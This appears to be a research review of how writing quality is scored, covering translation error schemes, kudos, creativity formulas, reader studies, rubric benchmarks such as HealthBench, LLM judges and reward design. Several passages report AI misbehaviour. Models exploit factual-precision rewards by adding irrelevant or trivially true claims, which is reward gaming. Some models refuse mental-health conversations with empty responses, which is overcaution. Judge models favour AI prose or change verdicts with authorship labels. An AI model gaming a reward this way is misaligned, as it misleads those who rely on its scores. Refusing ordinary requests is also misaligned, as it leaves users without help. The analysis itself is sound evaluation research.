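Automatic judges have the same difficulties. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave models a few examples of edits, the best model's marked passages overlapped with the writers' by 0.46, not far below the overlap of 0.57 among the writers themselves. Shaib and colleagues had less success with whole texts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, while people called about 35% slop, and the models' agreement with people was close to zero. Newer models may do better, but the copy-editors disagreed so much among themselves that it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

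### Competent and excellent texts

Even with perfect agreement, scores would still hit a ceiling, though at a slightly higher level of quality. An Answer C could contain everything in the corrected Answer B and also explain that the designers missed the danger because they had treated wind as a steady sideways push and hadn't considered how a moving deck changes the force on it. C would be the better answer, but both would score 100 because B isn't too general and has no clichés or padding.

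The scheme could add another fault, "lacks insight", and mark B for leaving out the explanation. But an annotator who had never seen C might not notice that anything was missing. Every text lacks some further insight, so the annotator needs to know in advance which ones to look for.

Suppose, then, that the scheme lists $K$ good features and deducts $w$ points for each one that is missing. A text with $k$ of them and no other faults scores

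$$\text{max} - w(K-k) = (\text{max} - wK) + wk$$

The right-hand side is a credit scheme that starts from a lower base and adds $w$ points for each good feature. Deducting points for missing strengths therefore ranks texts exactly as crediting those strengths would. The score also still has a ceiling, as it did with the yes-or-no labels for chatbots.

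## Crediting good passages alongside errors

An annotator who reads Answer C can credit its extra explanation even if nobody listed it in advance. Some schemes therefore have annotators mark strengths in the same pass as errors and add points for them.

### Kudos and quality points

The translation industry calls a mark for a strength "kudos". *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) used an industry version of MQM in which reviewers listed errors and could also give kudos for exceptionally good solutions.

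The American Translators Association does something similar in its certification exam. Graders add up the error points on a passage of 225 to 275 words, and a total of 18 or more fails, as Mariana and colleagues explain. Graders can also subtract up to three quality points for exceptional solutions, which can turn a fail into a pass only for translations with 18, 19 or 20 error points.

Scoring software can prevent reviewers from giving credit. The quality form in Trados Studio, a program for translators, accepts only values from 0 to 999, which the program subtracts. In the user forum thread *No kudos in Studio's standard TQA settings*, a user called Hugo asked how to award points. The vendor's AI assistant replied that Hugo could praise good translations in the comments, which don't affect the score. A separate plugin allows kudos, but Hugo found it complicated.

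Kudos can break the tie between Answer A and the corrected Answer B. If both start at 100 and an annotator gives B one point for explaining how the twisting grew, B scores 101. But if the scheme caps scores at 100, kudos can only offset deductions and can't separate two texts with no deductions.

### A creativity score for translations

Crediting good passages plays a much larger role in Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's work. They wanted to measure creativity in literary translation, which they define as a combination of novelty and acceptability. They included acceptability because measuring novelty alone would reward a machine for inventing things that aren't in the source.

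Two researchers first marked the "units of creative potential" in the source text, which are passages that a translator probably couldn't handle by routine, such as metaphors, puns, slang and cultural references. Reviewers then classified each translation of a unit as a reproduction if it kept the original idea or image, or as a creative shift if it departed from it. A reproduction receives no credit. A creative shift can make the wording more general, make it more specific or replace the image with another.

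*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) includes an example from an English story in which "Sally had emerged from her book". A Catalan translator wrote that she had lifted her head, which is a creative shift. The machine translation was that she had come out of the book, which is a reproduction.

The reviewers also marked errors, at 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and gave kudos worth 1 point each. The score is

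$$\text{creativity} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{units}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{kudos}}{\text{words in source}}\right)$$

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral tested this on a science fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut with 2,548 words and 185 units. Professional literary translators produced one Catalan and one Dutch version from scratch, and another in each language by correcting machine output. The third version was the raw output of a translation system trained on novels, of a kind that predates today's language models. Five other literary translators reviewed the texts without knowing how anyone had made them. These are the reviewers' average counts and the resulting scores:

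| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, human | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, corrected machine | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, human | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, corrected machine | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, machine | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

The Catalan human version has 82 shifts in 185 units, or 44.3%. Its error points minus kudos come to 26, or 1.0% of its 2,548 words. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives 43.3, which rounds to 43.

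The ranking matches the reviewers' overall opinions, but the error points alone produce the same ranking in both languages. Creative shifts mainly affect the distance between versions. In Catalan, the human version scores about 10 points higher than the corrected one, and 9 of those points come from creative shifts. An error count alone would have shown two fairly clean translations, one with somewhat more mistakes.

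Gerrits and colleagues later applied the formula to extracts of roughly 150 words from poems, short stories and thrillers. Human translations averaged between 30 and 62 in the three language pairs, while GPT-4o's averaged between −51 and −16, even though the prompt told it to translate creatively. The score has no lower limit, and one machine-translated Russian poem got −150.

### What a creative shift is worth

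In the Vonnegut story, each creative shift adds 100/185, or 0.54 points, and each error point subtracts 100/2,548, or 0.039 points. One shift offsets about 14 minor errors, or nearly one critical error. Kudos count for much less. The 31 kudos for the Dutch human version raised its score by 1.2 points, about as much as two extra shifts would have.

This exchange rate is a by-product of the formula. It equals the number of source words divided by the number of units, so it depends on how many difficult passages the researchers mark. The two researchers who marked the Vonnegut story agreed on only 77 units. Only one of them marked each of the other 108, and the team kept all 185. If it had kept only the 77, a shift would have offset 33 minor errors. In the extracts that Gerrits and colleagues used, which have a unit about every eight words, a shift offsets about eight.

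The formula also gives every creative shift the same credit, whether the translator makes a phrase vaguer or more precise. In the Dutch human version, 28 of the 79 shifts made the wording more general. That can be the right decision in a translation, but a scheme for finding dull writing would need to distinguish the two kinds of shift.

### A reader study of fifteen novels

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* tested a simpler scheme with ordinary readers. The researchers hired 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year and gave them the openings of 15 recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. Each opening was about 8,000 words long and came in two English versions. One was the published human translation, and AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced the other, reviewing and revising their drafts several times.

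Two readers per book first read both versions from beginning to end without knowing which was which. In 19 of the 30 comparisons, the reader would rather have continued with the human translation, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

At least a day later, the readers went through the same text again in 386 aligned pairs of passages, each about 300 words long. For every pair, a reader highlighted phrases that seemed especially good or poor, chose the better version and explained why. Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of the 772 comparisons (68%), a statistically significant lead.

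| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Good words per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Poor words per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |
| Good highlights | 2,099 | 1,260 |
| Poor highlights | 1,147 | 2,728 |

The researchers then gave each passage a net score, the number of words in good highlights minus the number in poor ones. Readers had chosen the version with the higher net score in 691 of 755 comparisons (91.5%), excluding 17 ties. Counting highlights instead of words gave 692 of 722 (95.8%), excluding 50 ties. The second method looks more accurate mainly because it excludes more comparisons. Each method matched the reader's choice in about 90% of all 772.

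That is a good result for a formula with no categories and no severity weights. However, the same person highlighted the phrases and chose the version in consecutive steps, so readers who already liked one version may have looked for phrases to justify it. A harder test would use one reader's highlights to predict the other reader's choice. The match would almost certainly be lower, because two readers of the same pair chose the same version only 64% of the time.

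Before highlighting, the readers had also guessed which version came from an AI, and in 28 of 30 cases they thought the one they preferred was human. This could have made them more generous when highlighting that version, but it can't explain much of the human translations' lead, because only 17 of the 30 guesses were right.

Readers chose the machine version in 4% of the comparisons for one novel and 88% for another, *Hooked* by Asako Yuzuki. Sometimes a single phrase helped, as when a reader of a different Japanese novel preferred the machine's "bento containers" to the human translator's "plastic containers". In 13 of the 15 books, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the machine version than in the human one.

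Translating into English may be easier for machines than translating into other languages. In a small follow-up, five readers compared human and machine translations of two of the novels into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 comparisons.

All three automatic metrics tested, LiTransProQA, COMETKiwi and MetricX, rated the machine translations better than the human ones, and each correlated negatively with the readers' choices. LiTransProQA, which uses a language model to answer a list of questions about literary quality, gave the machine versions 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. The near-perfect score is unsurprising, because the agents had revised their drafts against a modified version of the same questions. But COMETKiwi and MetricX also rated the machine versions better, although neither was used in the revisions.

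### Would the poor highlights have been enough?

The human versions had more good highlights and fewer poor ones, so a deduction-only score would also have put them ahead overall. The gap in poor words (57.8 per thousand) was larger than the gap in good words (39.3). The published match rates combine the two kinds of highlight, so they don't show how much the good ones added. Since the researchers have released the highlights, anyone could repeat the calculation with the poor ones alone.

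The readers' comments suggest that faults would often have been enough to explain their choices. In 439 of the 522 comparisons that the human translation won, the reader also criticized the machine version when explaining the choice. In the other 83, the reader made no such criticism, so a list of faults might have contained little.

The distribution of readers' highlights gives more support to crediting strengths. Only 3.9% of human passages and 6.7% of machine passages contained both good and poor highlights. Most of the human passages that readers praised therefore had no poor highlights, and a deduction-only scheme would have given these the top score. Where the machine's version also had no poor highlights, only the good highlights could have distinguished the two versions.

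These readers differ in too many ways from the students in Zhang and colleagues' study for a comparison to settle the question. Those students marked only errors and usually failed to rank human translations above the strongest machine ones. A proper test would have the same people annotate the same texts, then score the texts with and without the praise.

### When praise pays for an error

If credits and deductions go into the same total, a fine phrase can cancel a serious mistake. For example, the uncorrected Answer B lost 5 points for the wrong wind speed and 1 for the wrong month. An annotator might also give it kudos for the explanation of the twisting and the lesson about wind tunnels.

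| Points per kudos | Answer B | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 104 | 100 |

The two kudos, at 5 points each, add more than the two errors deduct. The reader still believes that a storm destroyed the bridge, because the good passages don't correct the wind speed.

This may be acceptable if the score is only used to decide which answer is more useful. Many people would choose B over A despite the mistake. It would be dangerous for a medicine label, because clear writing doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

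Existing schemes limit how far credit can offset errors. The translators' exam caps quality points at three, so they can cancel at most a sixth of the 18 points that fail a candidate. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral make each kudos worth only as much as one minor error, although their creative shifts have no such limit. They let reviewers reject an unacceptable solution, which then can't count as a shift. Reviewers rejected an average of 23 solutions in the Catalan machine translation and only one in the human version. But rejection removes credit only from the passage that contains the error, so an inventive metaphor on the first page can still offset a mistranslation on the last. A stricter scheme could withhold all credit from a text that contains a serious error.

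A cap also brings back the ceiling on scores. If a translation can earn at most three quality points, two error-free translations tie even if one has three excellent solutions and the other has ten. This doesn't matter for the exam, which only needs to decide who passes, but it would matter to someone comparing the best translators.

### Agreement about praise

Annotators may also disagree on what deserves praise. In the Vonnegut study, the Dutch reviewers gave the human translation an average of 31 kudos, while the Catalan reviewers gave theirs an average of 5. The Dutch version may have been more inventive, but the Dutch reviewers also gave it more than twice as many error points than the Catalan reviewers gave theirs, so they may simply have marked more of everything.

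Reviewers agreed fairly well on creative shifts. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Cohen's.

| Version | Errors | Creative shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan, human | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Catalan, corrected machine | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Catalan, machine | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Dutch, human | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Dutch, corrected machine | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Dutch, machine | 0.50 | 0.37 |

In five of the six versions, reviewers agreed more about shifts than about errors, and the difference was largest for the Catalan human translation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because all reviewers classified shifts at the same 185 places but had to find the errors themselves. A reviewer can give kudos anywhere, so kudos also lack the advantage of fixed places.

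Agreement was low in the study of 15 novels, where readers could also highlight anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two readers' highlights overlapped by 0.307, or by 0.217 when counting only phrases they gave the same label. So in roughly three out of ten overlaps, one reader praised wording that the other disliked. These figures combine good and poor highlights, so they don't show whether praise was less reliable than criticism.

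Choosing the passages in advance helps reviewers agree, but the two researchers who chose passages from the Vonnegut story differed on most of them. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) used an audience's choices instead. It studied five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote. A blogger had already asked between 264 and 530 people per film for their favourite quotations, and the paper used the 71 most popular.

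One of these lines is a rhymed couplet in which a kindergarten director, playing the wolf in a children's show, pretends to be menacing. Language models nearly always translate it accurately but without the rhyme, which loses the joke. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that scoring a whole text hides such failures because it averages a few decisive lines with thousands of routine ones. Their method only works when an audience has already identified the lines that matter, so it suits famous films better than new answers to new questions.

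Using a language model to mark errors can make scoring worse, because the model may penalize good passages. Gerrits and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors in translations that professionals had already annotated. Of the 38 solutions the professionals had given kudos, the model marked 15 as errors, seven of them major. One was a Dutch verb for splashing, used where the English had "pours". The professionals had also translated the texts, so they weren't entirely independent, but that hardly explains why the model marked phrases they admired as major errors.

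The model did no better when asked to look for creativity. Given the list of difficult passages, it found almost the same number of creative shifts in the human, corrected and machine translations (55, 56 and 54), although human annotators found the most in the human translations. Zamaraeva and colleagues' automatic judge for film quotations did produce scores that followed human judgments. The judge had a reference translation of each line and a short explanation of why the line was difficult, both checked by a person.

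## Judging specificity, insight and originality

A rubric lists in advance what a judge should look for, like the notes that helped the judge of film quotations. This works well for specific details, less well for insight and worst for originality.

### Counting supported details

One way to score specificity is to count the details that evidence supports. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, did this for reports that AI systems write after searching the web. For each report, a language model extracts every statement that cites a web page and merges duplicates, so repeating a fact earns nothing. It then reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. The two results, the number of supported statements and the share supported, correspond closely to detail level and factual precision. These are four of the 16 systems tested:

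| System | Supported statements per report | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.2 | 81% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.8 | 78% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.3 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 9.8 | 94% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of all 16 systems, but its reports contained fewer than a tenth as many supported statements as Gemini's.

Models can reliably judge whether a page supports a statement. On a sample of 100 statements, the model agreed with people on 96% of the supported ones and 92% of the unsupported ones. However, it checked only for support, so a report on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could raise its count of supported statements by adding sourced details about the paint on the towers.

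Rubrics deal with relevance by naming the details that matter. *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces a medical criterion that reads "States that oral iron supplements can lead to unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects", followed by nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples. According to the judge's instructions, an answer that mentions only cramps also meets the criterion, but a vague warning that iron "can have side effects" presumably wouldn't.

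Many criteria are this concrete. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, has 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, and roughly 40% of them name a number, an event or a document. Experts check the required facts against authoritative sources. Criteria tied to a particular example are optional unless the prompt requires that example, so answers can use other good examples.

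### How HealthBench adds and subtracts points

The criterion about iron supplements comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models respond in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. The criteria cover 5,000 conversations, mostly generated by AI models, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

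Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never 0, and criteria for things an answer should avoid have negative points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a conversation in which an emergency physician asks about updated guidance on cardiac arrests in hospital. The rubric for that conversation has ten criteria, including factual ones worth 10 and 8 points.

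A judge model, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single answer can score below zero. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and only this average is limited to the range 0 to 1. Each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

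Here is an invented rubric for the bridge question, with "yes" where an answer meets the criterion. Answer C is the corrected version of answer B, with an added explanation of why the designers missed the danger.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | Corrected B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how each twist made the next one larger | 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifies the deck's lack of stiffness against twisting | 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
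| Explains why the designers missed the danger | 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Mentions wind-tunnel tests of later bridges | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives a wind speed of about 40 miles an hour | 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gives a false wind speed | −6 | no | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | **0%** | **44%** | **80%** | **100%** |

The positive points add up to 25. Without correction, answer B scores 8 + 5 + 4 − 6 = 11, or 44%. Answer A, which got the maximum under deduction-only scoring, now scores 0.

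B also gives the wrong month for the opening of the bridge, but no criterion in the rubric mentions the month, so the mistake doesn't lower B's score. An annotator marking errors can penalize a mistake that nobody expected, but a rubric covers it only if its author anticipated it or included a general criterion about false statements.

As with kudos, strengths can offset errors. B gains more for its account of the twisting than it loses for its false wind speed. *ClinConsensus* is stricter about thin answers. It has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold of ten.

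### What happens when a model gives no answer

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied HealthBench's scoring to 20 models in 610 conversations about mental health. The best five models scored between 61% and 63%, too close together to separate statistically. On 119 harder conversations, no model scored above 42%. Current models are therefore still far from the top of this scale.

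Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in ten conversations and Claude Fable 5 in three, each time returning an empty response. A scheme that only deducted points for false statements would give an empty response the maximum score, because it contains none. Under HealthBench's formula, these responses scored near or below zero. An empty response can score below zero only if it meets a negative criterion, perhaps one that penalizes failing to give a warning.

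Flathers and colleagues used three judge models from different companies: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three ranked the 20 models in almost the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.93 and 0.95 for each pair of judges. But Gemini's scores were 7.7 percentage points above the average and Claude's were 4.5 below it, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. After the researchers corrected for these differences in severity, no judge noticeably favoured models from its own company.

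The agreement among the three judges shows that, with criteria this explicit, the choice of judge has little effect on the ranking. It doesn't prove that the judges are right, since all three could make the same mistakes.

### Insight in research reports

Insight is harder to define than detail. *DeepResearch Bench* looks for a report that "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights", which is partly circular. To make the definition usable, a judge model first writes criteria for the particular task and sets their weights. It then scores the report alongside a reference report, and the final score is

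$$\frac{\text{report's score}}{\text{report's score} + \text{reference's score}}$$

A result of 50% means the report is as good as the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because models tended to give every report a high score when they had nothing to compare it with.

Across the 16 systems, scores for insight ranged from 21 to 49, while scores for readability ranged only from 34 to 49. By this judge's scores, systems that write almost equally readable reports can differ greatly in depth. But the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reference reports came from Google's research agent, which also ranked first. Its lead over OpenAI's agent was small enough that any bias toward Google's models could have affected which came first.

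The researchers compared the judge with human experts on 50 Chinese tasks, with three experts per task. The judge chose the same report as the experts' average in 71% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another 68% of the time. An average of three opinions is easier to predict than one, so this doesn't make the judge better than an expert. A simple request for a score matched the experts in only 59% of pairs. Dropping the reference report reduced the judge's agreement from 71% to 67%, but dropping all the weights hardly changed it.

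*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by people instead. Each of its 101 prompts has 20 to 43 criteria. One category, synthesis, covers whether a report connects information from different sources "rather than merely listing facts". For example, a summary of several studies on renewable energy should identify trends across them and draw conclusions.

The scoring resembles HealthBench's, with weights from −5 to 5 and half credit for a criterion that a report partly meets. The best of the three commercial systems tested scored 68%. About half of all failures were failures to synthesize information or to cover what a well-informed reader would expect. The systems did much better at finding facts explicitly requested in the prompt.

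Nine experts also judged the reports, so Sharma and colleagues could measure how well models applied the criteria. When the only options were "met" and "not met", the models' average F1 across the two labels was between 0.72 and 0.76. Random guessing would give about 0.5 at best, and the researchers cite 0.71 for HealthBench's judge. They put their own judges 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. Allowing "partly met" lowered the average F1 to between 0.53 and 0.57, although three labels are also harder to match than two.

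The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised it by 0.01 to 0.03. Asking a language model to expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2, probably because this slightly changed their meaning. Longer reports from two of the systems tended to score somewhat higher, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from useful content and how much from a bias towards length.

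An insight becomes easier to check once someone has named it. In the bridge rubric, "explains why the designers missed the danger" is almost as easy to verify as the wind speed. But under this criterion, a judge can reward only an insight the rubric's author already had. Under a general criterion about analysing causes, the judge could also reward an unexpected insight, but would have to decide what counts as deep. Neither study's main agreement figures separate insight from the other qualities, so they don't show how well judges recognize it.

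### Fourteen tests for stories

People who write scoring criteria can't name an original idea in advance, because an idea they already have in mind is no longer new to the judge. Tests of originality therefore have to use general questions.

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would assess the creativity of a short story. The researchers condensed the 126 replies into 14 yes-or-no tests, which they called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing after an older psychological test. Three of them concern originality:

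- whether an average reader would get a unique and original idea from the story
- "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?"
- whether the story's form is original

The question about clichés tests for an absence, so a plain story could pass it just by avoiding familiar phrases. The other two questions require something new. The remaining 11 tests cover areas such as pacing, plot turns and character development. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

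Ten other experts applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 that models had written from the same plots, with three experts reading each story. On average, the professional stories passed 85% of the tests, Claude 1.3's passed 30%, and ChatGPT's passed 9%. The models date from 2023, so the gap is now only of historical interest.

The agreement figures are more useful today. The experts agreed moderately on single tests, with an average kappa of 0.41, and more closely on a story's total score, with a correlation of 0.69. Experts may disagree about whether a particular plot turn is surprising and still largely agree about which stories are more creative overall. The models of the time could not replace the experts, because the correlation between their judgements was close to zero.

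### Newer model judges

Later judges have improved on that result. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gave the judge the original *New Yorker* story and asked how each model-written story compared with it on each test. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the stories, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. With this method, Claude 3.5 ranked 75% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 64% for the best judge without a reference story.

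This gain amounts to only four of 36 pairs, because there were just three model-written stories for each of 12 plots. The researchers also searched for the pass mark that best reproduced the experts' rankings, which would overstate the method's agreement with the experts if they used the same stories for the search and the test.

Judge models do better on simpler tasks. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model rated answers to a test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. The model's ratings agreed with people's at a Kendall's tau of 0.49, while people agreed with one another at 0.39. Another judge reached a correlation of 0.31 on a more complex, multi-step creativity task. *CreativityPrism* (2025), whose tasks include the 14 story tests, reports that all its judge models passed a statistical test for whether a model can replace a human annotator.

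Other experiments are less encouraging. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared four automatic measures on texts they had sorted into creative and uncreative. Their model judge gave creative plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and uncreative ones 2.02. But all the creative plots came from people and all the uncreative ones from models, so a judge that merely recognized machine prose could have produced the same result. On introductions to research papers, where the creative examples were accepted papers and the uncreative ones rejected, the judge's averages were almost identical. When the same judge rated the same text three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40% of cases.

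### Two hundred short stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and a language model rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written each one.

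The researchers first tested measures that need no judge. One of these, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web, and its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07. Another, perplexity, measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and readers gave the more unpredictable stories slightly lower ratings. Both depend on wording, and a story can express a very familiar idea in new words. Most of the correlations between such measures and the readers' ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2.

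The model judge had a different problem, as these average ratings out of 5 show:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers found little difference between the two groups on these qualities. The judge preferred the AI stories and gave them all full marks for creativity and originality, so those ratings can't rank them. Scores again reached the maximum, even though the scheme had no deductions. The AI stories came from five models, so the judge seems to have favoured AI prose in general, although Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference.

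For the human-written stories, whose ratings varied more, the judge's agreement with readers (Kendall's tau) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration is mostly about the amount of detail, so its higher agreement fits the evidence that models judge details more reliably.

The study is limited in important ways because it used one open-weight judge and the two groups of stories were written from different prompts. Stronger judges may do better, and disagreement among the readers would also lower the correlations. Still, the result resembles the near-chance scores of most model judges on WritingPreferenceBench. Judges that do well when they have a reference story or a simple task can't yet be trusted to rate an ordinary story on their own.

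### What authorship labels do to a judge

The preference for AI prose can reverse when the judge learns who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of the retellings, then asked 556 people and 13 models to choose which version better matched each style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw the true authors and some saw the labels swapped.

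| Share choosing the AI version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Both groups favoured text they believed a person had written, and the effect was about two and a half times as large for the models. In the science fiction exercise, for example, the models chose the AI version 78.9% of the time without labels, but 46.2% of the time when it was correctly labelled as AI-generated. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 judgements, so the averages over all 30 styles are better evidence of the size of the effect.

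Authorship labels influenced judgements even when a text broke a rule that anyone could check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version 29% of the time under its true label, but 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, the same change of label lowered the rate from 39% to 18%.

In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions and explained their choices. Swapping the labels changed which text they chose in about a third of cases. When a model discussed the rules of a style under both sets of labels, it used them to favour a different text each time in 30% of cases. This happened in 13% of cases for novelty and 9% for clarity.

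Matching a style isn't the same as being original, and the models in the first experiment date from 2025 or earlier. But hiding the author's identity takes no extra work, so anyone using a model to judge writing should hide it. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study preferred AI prose without seeing any labels, so hiding the author's identity doesn't remove that preference.

### How much weight each strength can carry

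Specific details can now count for a lot in a score, because a judge can check a named fact against a source, and different judges rank models in nearly the same order when physicians have written out what to look for. The remaining difficulty is choosing the right details, which takes someone who knows the subject.

Named insights can also count toward the score, but with somewhat less confidence, because a judge must decide whether the text explains a connection or only mentions it. A general rating for depth is more doubtful. It seems reasonable for comparing systems over many reports, especially alongside a good reference, but a difference of a few points between two reports means little.

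Judging originality is still largely a matter of taste, but the experts' agreement on total scores shows that taste isn't arbitrary. Several experienced readers answering a range of questions can produce a usable ranking of stories. A single model's rating is too unreliable to add to a total that also includes factual errors, where it could outweigh a mistake everyone agrees on. It is safer to report originality separately. A scorer can leave originality out for the bridge question, since readers want to know why the deck fell and don't need a new theory.

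## What each scoring formula pays a model to write

When a score is used just to grade finished texts, its formula affects only how they rank. Once the score becomes a training reward, the model adapts its writing to the formula, so a quirk that barely matters in a ranking can change how long and specific the answers become. Simple algebra shows how each formula would change the writing.

Suppose a model chooses the number of claims, $n$, in an answer. Each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and each error loses $w$ points. Real claims differ in risk, and one mistake often leads to another, but this simple case is enough to show how the formulas differ.

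### Three ways to charge for errors

Google's version of MQM adds up the penalties, so the expected reward is

$$-npw$$

Each claim lowers the expected score by $pw$ and adds nothing, so writing no claims ($n = 0$) scores best whenever there is any risk of error. A smaller severity weight reduces the loss from each claim but doesn't change the best choice.

Dividing the penalties by the number of claims gives $-pw$ for any $n$, so an answer no longer scores higher just for being short. But some claims are more likely to be wrong than others, and a model can still raise its score by leaving those out. Suppose it could make five claims, with error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If it writes only the first, its average error rate is 1%. Adding the others one at a time raises the average to 1.5%, 2.7%, 4.5% and 7.6%, so the highest-scoring answer contains only the first claim.

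Adding a claim improves the average only if it is safer than the claims already there, so safe filler raises the score of an answer that contains something risky. For example, another 100 words of harmless background would raise Answer B's length-adjusted score from 94 to 97. Factual precision has the same weakness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can exploit a reward based on factual precision by adding true but irrelevant information or by making statements so general that they are trivially true.

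Dividing by the number of claims also leaves the score of an empty answer undefined, so designers have to choose one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers two versions of a truthfulness reward. One averages a truthfulness score over all the claims and gives 0 if there are none. The other skips claims that match a checklist of verified facts and gives the full score of 1 if no others remain. An empty answer therefore gets full marks from the second version, but nothing from a separate reward for covering the checklist. The second version also discourages new ideas, because a claim that isn't on the checklist can never raise the truthfulness score above 1 and will usually lower it.

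All-or-nothing scoring pays 1 if the whole answer is free of errors and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $(1-p)^n$. Here are the three formulas with $p = 0.05$ and $w = 5$:

| Claims | Summed penalties | Penalties per claim | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.77 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50 | −12.5 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

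Chen, Asai and colleagues propose an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR. A language model compares the answer with web documents and gives it a 1 if it finds no contradiction. An answer of "I don't know" also gets a 1.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, unlike summed penalties, errors after the first don't lower the score any further. If each claim independently has probability $p$ of being wrong, adding a claim to an answer that already has $n$ claims lowers the expected score by $p(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.05$, that is 0.05 for the first claim and 0.004 for the fifty-first, so the pressure to cut is strongest on answers that are already short. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests treating a long answer with any falsehood as an error, but concedes that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are.

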